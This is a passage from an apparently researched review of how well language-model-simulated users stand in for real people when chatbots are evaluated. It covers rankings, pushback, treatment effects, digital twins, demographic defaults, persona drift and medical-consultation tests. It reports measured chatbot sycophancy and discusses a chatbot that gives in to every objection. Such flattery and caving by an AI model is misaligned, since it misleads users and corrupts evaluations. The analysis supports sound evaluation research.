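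The two results are compatible because individual errors cancel over some 1,800 trials. For example, Sim-Dynamic ranked the chatbot in first position best more than six times as often as the one in last position. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the positions, so this bias helped and hurt each chatbot equally and did not distort the average ranking. An evaluator who always listed her new model first would have measured mostly the bias. Accurate averages are also of little use to anyone developing personalized chatbots, which are meant to suit the individual.

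The same chatbots also showed more sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, with simulated users than with people. The difference was 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 10, with a language model scoring every message. The further training that the experiment studied had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points in the human conversations, so replacing people with simulated users changed the score almost as much as the training did.

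Some of this difference probably comes from what the simulated users wrote. They kept to long-running policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied the most. They were also much more sycophantic, with an average score of 3.41 compared with 1.18 for real people.

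Kirk and colleagues then looked at how the two sides influenced each other from one message to the next, in conversations with at least three user messages. They predicted each side's sycophancy from the other side's previous message, allowing for its own previous score:

| Path | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's sycophancy → user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy → chatbot's next message | +0.151 | −0.084 |

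With real people, a user message that was one point more sycophantic was followed by a chatbot message that was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, so each side encouraged the other. With simulated users, the chatbot became slightly less sycophantic after a flattering message. Someone using this simulation to test whether chatbots and users encourage each other's flattery would wrongly conclude that the chatbot reduces it.

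The two estimates describe different ranges of behavior, because people almost never flattered the chatbot, while simulated users began with a high level of flattery and increased it. Neither estimate comes from randomly assigned flattery, so the reversal does not prove that chatbots respond differently to the same flattery. But an evaluator who relies on the simulation sees only the range of behavior that simulated users produce.

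GPT-4o was already an old model when *PRISM-X* appeared, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but relatively naive. Better simulators might agree more closely with individuals, but the experiment still shows that a correlation of 0.98 between overall rankings is weak evidence of other kinds of agreement.

### Pushback and the stance gap

The same separation appears with newer models and ordinary chatbot users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* uses WildChat conversations in which the user states a position and the assistant challenges or endorses it. A simulator generates the user's next message from the conversation up to that point, so its message and the real user's recorded one respond to the same assistant reply. A language model then classifies whether each message pushes back, either by doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant wrote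 or by insisting on the user's position.

Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The study defines the stance gap D as the difference between these two effects:

D = [P(pushback after challenge) − P(pushback after endorsement)] for the simulator − the same difference for real users.

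For Luna, D is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −17 to −8. D leaves out errors in level, so a simulator that always pushed back 10 points too often would have a D of zero. The study reports level errors separately as the level gap, the simulator's average pushback minus that of real users.

| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | D (points) | Level gap (points) |
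|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 | +26.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 | −5.0 |

Sonnet pushed back more than twice as often as people did, the worst match in the table, but the assistant's stance changed Sonnet's behavior about as much as it changed people's. Luna's rate of pushback was closer to people's, but the assistant's stance had no effect on it. The Claude results come from about 200 conversations, too few to tell whether Haiku differs from Luna or from real users.

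One attempt to repair Luna gave it, before each test conversation, real users' replies from other conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's overall rate of pushback fell towards the human rate, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, so the examples improved its average without reproducing the effect of the assistant's stance.

Luna's objections mostly depended on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back after 21% of the assistant's challenges that another language model judged correct and 49% of those it judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. In one conversation, the user had argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user repeated the argument. Luna, writing as the same user, replied that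 the user's own argument fails because the infinite time comes from the choice of coordinates.

This matters for sycophancy tests, in which a simulated user disagrees with the tested model to see whether it abandons a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot that gives in to every objection has challenged 100 users correctly and 100 incorrectly. With real users who reply at the rates above, it would abandon about 19 correct positions and 24 incorrect ones, so giving in would barely improve its final answers. With Luna, it would abandon 21 correct positions and 49 incorrect ones, so a test that scored the final answers would mistake always giving in for a sensible willingness to accept correction. According to the study, such a simulator tests fact-checking more than the ability to hold a position under social pressure. Scripting when the user objects avoids part of the problem, but then the test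 can't show how often real users would object.

The evidence for Luna's stance gap is weaker than its narrow interval suggests, because language models made all the labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled which replies were challenges, and GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the simulators, labeled which messages were pushback. Nobody labeled the messages by hand under the study's own definitions. D was also negative with one of the two other models tried as judges, but near zero with the other.

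The result also depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, 21% of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misread the request. The study doesn't count these as pushback, but a closer reading, again by a language model, found that about half were insistence presented as clarification. Counting half of them shrinks D to about −5 points, and counting all of them makes it slightly positive. The challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations and were not randomly assigned. The safest conclusion is that simulators differ in how they respond to disagreement, so a developer should measure this for the one she uses.

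### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Social scientists have much more data on this problem because they can compare simulated respondents with large randomized experiments. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant either read one of 11 messages about climate change or joined a control group that read none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, through a tedious task that people could do to have trees planted.

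Three inexpensive language models simulated every participant from a short profile, plus the message for those who had received one. Li and Ji measured two errors on the same simulated answers. The first, which they call statistical realism, is the average distance between each person's real and simulated scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is the distance between the real and simulated treatment effects.

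The benchmark was ordinary regression models fitted to human data. The language models' error for individual answers was 24 to 26 points, almost as good as the regressions' 23 to 24. Their error for treatment effects was about 9 points, about twice the regressions' 4. Across countries, the two errors had a correlation of only 0.10, so accurate individual answers for Chile were little evidence of an accurate estimate of the messages' effects there.

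Li and Ji also chose a prompt the way a careful evaluator would. Before an experiment, she has no treatment effects to check against, so she tries several prompts on people in the control group and keeps the most realistic one. The most realistic prompt included the real answers of six similar people. It made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, even though the examples for people who had read a message came from others who had read the same message. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8 points to 44.

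A different prompt, which had the model work through a person's values and beliefs before answering, improved the effects in eight of nine combinations. The evaluator could not reliably have chosen this prompt based on realism, because it sometimes improved realism and sometimes worsened it.

One source of error was that simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. In the human data, the correlation between belief and action was only 0.11, since many people who worry about the climate did little of the tedious work. In the simulated data it was 0.39, and the prompt about values, which gave the most accurate treatment effects, raised it to 0.75, the furthest from the human figure. If chatbot evaluations share this fault, simulated users whose minds a chatbot has changed will act on their new beliefs far more reliably than real people would.

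The pattern held in two further climate experiments with 20,785 people, but it may not hold for other topics, and all three language models were small and old for 2026. Larger models may estimate effects better, but a developer would still have to show this by comparing the estimated effects with effects measured in real people, because realistic answers would not be enough to establish it.

### Predicting the results of experiments

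More encouraging evidence comes from the trial with 70 American survey experiments that Bickley recounts. In the original working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each condition of each experiment. The predicted effect was the difference in average answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so the model was not simply remembering the results.

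Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be far too large. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is 1. The version later published in *Nature* reports that GPT-4 did exaggerate the effects. GPT-4 also did less well on a second collection of megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. One would expect this if part of the high correlation came from telling strong treatments from weak ones across very different subjects. Comparing two versions of one chatbot is harder, because their effects are probably similar in size.

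Exaggerated effects can also lead researchers to recruit too few people. Researchers often use a pilot to decide how many people to recruit, and the number they need falls with the square of the expected effect. If a simulated pilot overstates an effect fivefold, they would recruit one twenty-fifth of the people they need.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions in the original study correlated poorly with the results of field experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a purpose-built system that did better, predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. The system performed worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in alignment evaluation.

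Small changes of wording test more directly whether a simulator responds to the treatment. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's moral ratings of 464 scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a word or two in 30 of those scenarios to give them a very different meaning. In the ratings below, negative numbers mean immoral.

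| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly mosquito could get in | +1.22 | −3.28 |

Checking only the original scenarios would have shown excellent agreement and hidden the fact that the simulation almost entirely missed the effect of the change. GPT-4o mini did respond to some edits. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating rose by 1.35 points and people's by 1.14. Newer models may well respond to the mosquito edit too. But many alignment evaluations also compare two messages that differ by a sentence or less, such as a reply with and without a warning, and agreement on familiar texts doesn't show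 that a simulator will detect the difference.

Familiarity with an experiment can also make a simulator look better than it is. People tend to keep a preselected option (the default effect). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) found that simulated people showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. Validating a simulator on famous experiments may therefore mainly show that its training data described them.

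### Differences between groups

A simulation can get the average effect right and still be wrong about who is affected. In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with how effects differed by gender or ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* reports that another team reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. Many of the harms that worry alignment researchers are interactions. For example, a chatbot might mislead lonely people but not others.

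Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that when simulated respondents give plain opinions, they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These exaggerations can cancel out in a national average. If 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group support a policy, a simulation that puts them at 90% and 10% still gives the correct total of 50%. But it shows a gap of 80 points instead of 20, and a developer who relied on it would think that the two groups need different chatbots.

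### One person and their digital twin

Giving the model more information about each person, as a digital twin does, might reduce stereotyping. Peng and colleagues tested this with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers and had it simulate that person in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes. The same people also completed the studies themselves.

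They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people with higher scores tend to have twins with higher scores.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
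| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers score. Adding hundreds of extra answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Given the full information, it might answer 3 and 5. Both answers are still one point off, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

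The twins' averages missed the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so they would understate how many people react in unusual ways.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5) reports better results with a newer model and richer information. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. When they answered the same questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers matched their original ones. Simulations given only demographics matched 60.4% of the original answers, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Simulations given the interviews and surveys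 matched 72.8%.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the contrast with Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes and circumstances that people discuss in a long interview about their lives. They removed questions that the interview repeated, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether someone would apply for a job that uses an algorithm to select candidates. A chatbot evaluation is usually closer to Peng and colleagues' questions, because it measures a person's reaction to a new conversation.

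Simulations that gave more accurate individual answers still exaggerated experimental effects. In five experiments, the simulations with full information made effects a median of 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times for those that used only demographics. The effects in the full-information simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects, though five experiments can't establish much about correlation. In one experiment, the demographics-only simulations showed a significant effect where real people showed none.

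The two-hour life-story interviews made the model better at predicting what people would say about politics and religion, but no better at predicting how much money they would give away. Participants played the dictator game and four similar games for real payments. Simulations that used interviews and surveys were no closer to people's choices than those that used only demographics. They were also worse at predicting who would be more generous, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for demographics alone.

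## Selection and the population a simulator represents

In Levitt and List's theory, selection is about who agrees to take part in a study. Simulated evaluations add two problems that are often also called selection. A short persona prompt leaves most of a person's traits open, so the model fills them in, and the resulting people may not resemble the users the evaluator has in mind. Like volunteering, this threatens external validity. The model may also fill in the traits differently across the conditions of an experiment, which is called user drift and threatens internal validity.

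### Who volunteers

Every twin experiment uses volunteers as its benchmark. *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving money to parents, compared its Oxford participants with a household survey of the same region and found that women and graduates were overrepresented. Its findings held when it allowed for this. *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?* cites research that found student volunteers to be a suitable group for studying social behavior, so volunteering doesn't always distort a result.

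Seshadri and colleagues recruited mostly through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Prolific had few users in Nigeria, so they relied on participants there to refer others. Everyone had agreed to spend 35 to 40 minutes talking to a chatbot. People who strongly dislike chatbots probably didn't sign up, but they may have to use them as customers. A simulator that matched the participants perfectly would still leave those customers out.

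### Whom a simulator resembles by default

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared models' replies in social situations with and without demographic labels. The replies usually changed least when the labels described someone middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white or politically centrist, which suggests that the models assume these traits when the prompt leaves them out. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models the answers to a personality test and asked them to invent the people behind the answers. The invented people were 28 to 32 years old on average and lived mostly in major American cities. Llama 3.1 70B made about 22% of them women, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B made none. The two studies found different default ages, so the person a model assumes by default probably depends on the model and the task.

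In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among different groups of people. With no demographic information in the prompt, every model came closest to college-educated raters, and most came closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. The models matched men and women about equally well.

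Seshadri and colleagues tested how simulators affect an agent's score on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. In their first comparison, which changed only the simulator, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time across all 115 tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise the score by almost 9 percentage points without changing the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

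For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. GPT-4o had attempted every task five times as both agent and customer, and a task's level was its success rate in those runs. They summarized the mismatch with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An invented example with three levels:

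| Level | Share of human conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 20% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 points. The overall success rates, 44% with simulated users and 46% with people, are only 2 points apart because the errors at different levels mostly cancel.

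The results were similar for the American participants. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with them and 50% of the time with simulated users, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks is an artifact, because the same five runs were used to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. New simulated runs on that group would probably have scored above zero too. This explains less of the error at the 60% level, which is near the average for all retail tasks, but that level has only three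 tasks. Later audits also found faults in this version of τ-bench's tasks and scoring, as Zhou and colleagues point out, although people and simulated users faced the same faults.

The results differed most between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
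|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

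The whole table uses the same set of simulated conversations, so the differences in calibration error come entirely from the people. The simulator's average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. This gap can't be attributed to dialect alone, because the study kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, and left out people who mix the two dialects.

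Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping customers who misread or forget part of what they came for.

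### Naming the group in the prompt

Telling the simulator whom to play, the obvious fix, can reduce the error for one group and increase it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Asking the simulator to be less polite, without mentioning any group, also had uneven effects, lowering the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raising it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

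Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt can make a model's ratings less like that group's. Instruction-tuned models matched Black raters' offensiveness ratings less well when asked to rate as a Black person would than when given no persona. Black raters had scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the scores by 0.039. These shifts seem to reflect a belief about who takes offense, whether or not it was true.

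The same persona prompts helped every group when Occhipinti and colleagues used versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training may be the source of the problem. Simulated users are nearly always instruction-trained models, because only those can reliably play a part.

### How the condition changes the user

Gui and Toubia (2023) noticed user drift while simulating shoppers. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, they asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each of 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the usual one. About 1,000 Americans answered the same question. As the price rose, people became less likely to say they would buy, but the simulated shoppers became more likely at first and then less likely, even excluding the odd case of a free product.

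To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also reported a higher price at the last purchase, higher prices for rival products and a later expiration date. These things go together in ordinary life, since a high price often means an expensive store. But an experimenter who raises one price wants everything else to stay the same. The prompt "the product is priced at $6" could mean that the experimenter set the price or that a shopper happened to find the product at that price, and the correct answer depends on which is meant.

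Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, turned this finding into a general account that also covers conversations with AI agents. In an observational study, people end up in a condition for their own reasons rather than by random assignment. Serious athletes seek out technical coaches, for instance, so comparing the clients of technical and casual coaches also means comparing athletes with people who exercise less. Language models learn mostly from observational records.

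Suppose an evaluator tests two health-coaching agents on a simulated 30-year-old man, using the same persona prompt for both. One agent discusses training in technical terms, and the other talks generally about staying active. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model simulating the man may write as a serious athlete in the first and as someone who rarely exercises in the second. The two agents' ratings would then come from different kinds of people.

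In the notation of Lin and colleagues, A is the condition, L the traits in the persona prompt, X all of the person's traits and Y the response. With real people in a randomized experiment, the average response to condition a is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX.

The integral takes the average response of each kind of person X and weights it by how common that kind is among people with traits L. With simulated users, the average is

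E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX.

Only the weights have changed. They now depend on a, so each condition has its own population.

Suppose two agents are equally good. Some users are easy to please and give any agent an 8, and the rest are hard to please and give any agent a 5. The first agent's manner leads the simulator to write as an easy-to-please user 70% of the time, while the second agent's manner does so 40% of the time.

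| | Easy users | Hard users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 |
| Second agent | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 |

The evaluator sees an advantage of 0.9 points that doesn't exist. Running thousands more conversations would make her estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Drift can also hide a real difference. If the second agent raised every user's rating by 0.9, the two averages would be equal.

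### Detecting drift with negative control outcomes

An evaluator can't see all of a simulated user's implied traits, so Lin and colleagues borrow a test from epidemiology that uses a negative control outcome, which is something the treatment can't affect but the suspected bias would. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Marc Lipsitch and colleagues with popularizing the term and stresses that a variable must meet both conditions. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an example. Older people who had the flu vaccine went to the hospital less often than others during the flu season, but the difference was about as large before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. The vaccinated people were probably healthier to start with.

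For a simulated user, the negative control can be a question about race or citizenship, asked after the conversation. An agent that recommends books can't change a person's race, so if the races users report differ between conditions, the population has changed.

Lin and colleagues measure the change with the total variation distance (TVD), which adds up the differences in how often each answer z occurs and halves the sum:

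TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, when the answers are distributed identically, to 1, when they don't overlap. For the easy and hard users, it is ½ (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3. Multiplying this by the 3-point gap between their ratings gives the false effect of 0.9. If the two kinds of user had given the same ratings, the distance would still be 0.3, but the drift would have produced no false effect. A large distance is therefore a sign of possible bias but doesn't measure its size.

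Small samples also inflate the measured distance. If a trait splits evenly and nothing has drifted, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 conversations per condition, the number Lin and colleagues ran per persona for most models. The average rises to about 0.25 with five conversations, the number they ran for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Adjusting the persona

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add traits to the persona prompt until the two populations look alike:

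1. Give the simulated user a persona with an age and sex taken from a real person, and run it many times in both conditions.
2. After each run, ask about the outcome, the negative controls and some further traits, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer can't influence another.
3. Calculate the TVD for each persona and average over personas. Stop if the average is below a chosen threshold.
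4. Otherwise, pool the answers about further traits from both conditions, pick one set at random for each persona, and add it to the prompt for both conditions.
5. Start again from the beginning with the longer persona.

Drawing equally from both conditions prevents either one alone from determining the population. In the earlier example, about 55% of the personas would be easy to please, and each of those would have that trait with both agents.

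Lin and colleagues tried this with six models in two kinds of experiment. In one, the simulated user read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then answered a survey question about it. In the other, the user asked an agent for a book or a film, and the agent praised or disparaged a particular title. Before any adjustment, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions for most models.

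In the survey experiment, the adjustment eventually reduced the distance, but adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased it for several models. Adding religion helped, as did adding questions directly related to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants. The estimated treatment effects moved during the early rounds and then settled, as one would expect if drift had been distorting them. Results for the book and film agents were mixed. Gemma 4 31B improved on both, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved on either.

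GPT-OSS-20B and the very small Gemma 3 4B drifted least for films. Lin and colleagues suspect that weaker models drift less because they infer less about the user. These models were also the worst at remembering the persona they had been given, which supports that explanation. If it is correct, drift may get worse as models improve.

The treatment could have affected some of the negative controls in the survey experiment. Some were questions about how much priority the government should give to terrorism or health care, which a real person might also answer differently after reading about border security. Race avoids this problem because a treatment can't change it, but it may be unrelated to how someone chooses a film. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's problems, adds that opposing biases can cancel out and produce a reassuring result.

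More importantly, Lin and colleagues ran no human version of these experiments, so they could not check whether an estimate that stopped changing had settled on the right value. They also found that some traits of the overall population shifted as the personas grew, so an evaluator can end up comparing two groups that match each other but no longer represent her users.

### Whether richer personas help

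Longer personas leave less for the model to fill in, but they can skew the sample if a model also writes the added details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, built simulated American voters in layers. They began with age, sex, race and state from census data. Models then added income and occupation, then political views and hobbies, and finally wrote free-form descriptions. In a simulated 2024 presidential election, the census personas came closest to the real result. Each added layer moved the vote further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The simulated voters also preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Lin and colleagues' procedure, which adds the model's own answers to the persona, may carry the same risk.

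Other studies disagree about whether more detailed personas help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that longer personas made simulated people more alike and often less accurate. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), detailed personas led to much the same design preferences as personas with no features. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), however, personality test scores came closer to human ones as profiles grew more detailed and realistic, and the paper attributes most reported failures to too little detail. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, since a long profile contains a lot about someone's personality and perhaps very little about which web page they would like.

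Detail from real people is safer. The interviews that Park and colleagues used improved both individual answers and estimated treatment effects. But even true details can distort a decision by drawing attention to themselves. When Gui and Toubia stated a rival product's price to hold it constant, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, whereas real shoppers often don't compare the prices. In another test, they started with 14 demographic facts about real consumers and added psychological measures one at a time, and the errors shrank at first and then grew.

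Stating a trait also works badly for simulating people who have no strong view. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied a simulated user's appetite for risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the color of a phone case, changed with it. When the persona stated a color preference, the choice almost never changed. When it stated that the user had no preference, the choice still changed noticeably in 38 to 76% of test cases, depending on the model. With detailed life stories, the figure was still 41 to 71%.

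This can distort an experiment even when the models correctly report that the user is indifferent. Ren and colleagues had simulated users choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, with a note that the brochure colors were random. Giving the users a taste for risk raised the share choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, but by only 69.5 points when it was muted. This is not quite the drift that Lin and colleagues describe, because Ren and colleagues changed the persona rather than the agent it talks to. But it suggests that an evaluator can't hold a trait constant just by writing that the user doesn't care about it.

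Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. Their revised prompt explained that the researchers had drawn the price at random and that the customer didn't know this. GPT-4o mini's average error in the share of people who would buy fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, and newer models improved too. The revised prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert instead of playing the customer, so some of the gain may come from that change. Training the model on people's answers about other kinds of products helped far more, cutting the error to 13 points, or 11 when the prompts in training and testing both described the experiment. All of these results come from single questions about a purchase. In a test of a chatbot, the prompt would have to describe the experiment, and the model would still have to write every message as a customer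 unaware of it.

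## Context and what simulated users know, say and tolerate

A simulator that represents the right people can still put them in the wrong situation. Context is the information, instructions, norms and interface that surround a choice. A woman who asks a chatbot about her headache feels the pain, types on a small screen, has a sense of how people talk to a machine, and perhaps has a wrong idea of the cause. A simulated user works from a prompt that describes the headache and from training data that covers a good deal of neurology.

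### What a case description leaves out

Many tests of medical chatbots start from a written case in which an expert has already picked out and dated the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a case and a patient's own account the preformulation gap. The patient has to notice that something is a symptom, remember when it began, and report it, often before anyone has asked. Doctors help by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

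Adding a simulated patient to the test still leaves out most of what a real patient has to do, because the simulated patient's prompt usually contains the finished case. If the prompt describes a severe pain under the right ribs that comes on after fatty meals, whoever wrote it has already noticed and remembered the details. The simulated patient only has to report them, and a language model has little trouble repeating what its prompt contains. A real patient with the same pain may type only that her stomach hurts.

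### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much information is lost when people report the details of a medical case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on which of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so that readers had to work out what mattered.

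The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could talk to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group supplied 600 answers.

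Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients:

| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People gained nothing from the chatbot on these tasks, even though it could name a relevant condition almost every time when given the scenario directly.

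A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of the transcripts, depending on the chatbot, which is about 26 percentage points below what the chatbots achieved alone. So part of the failure happened when people described the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and 16 of them opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

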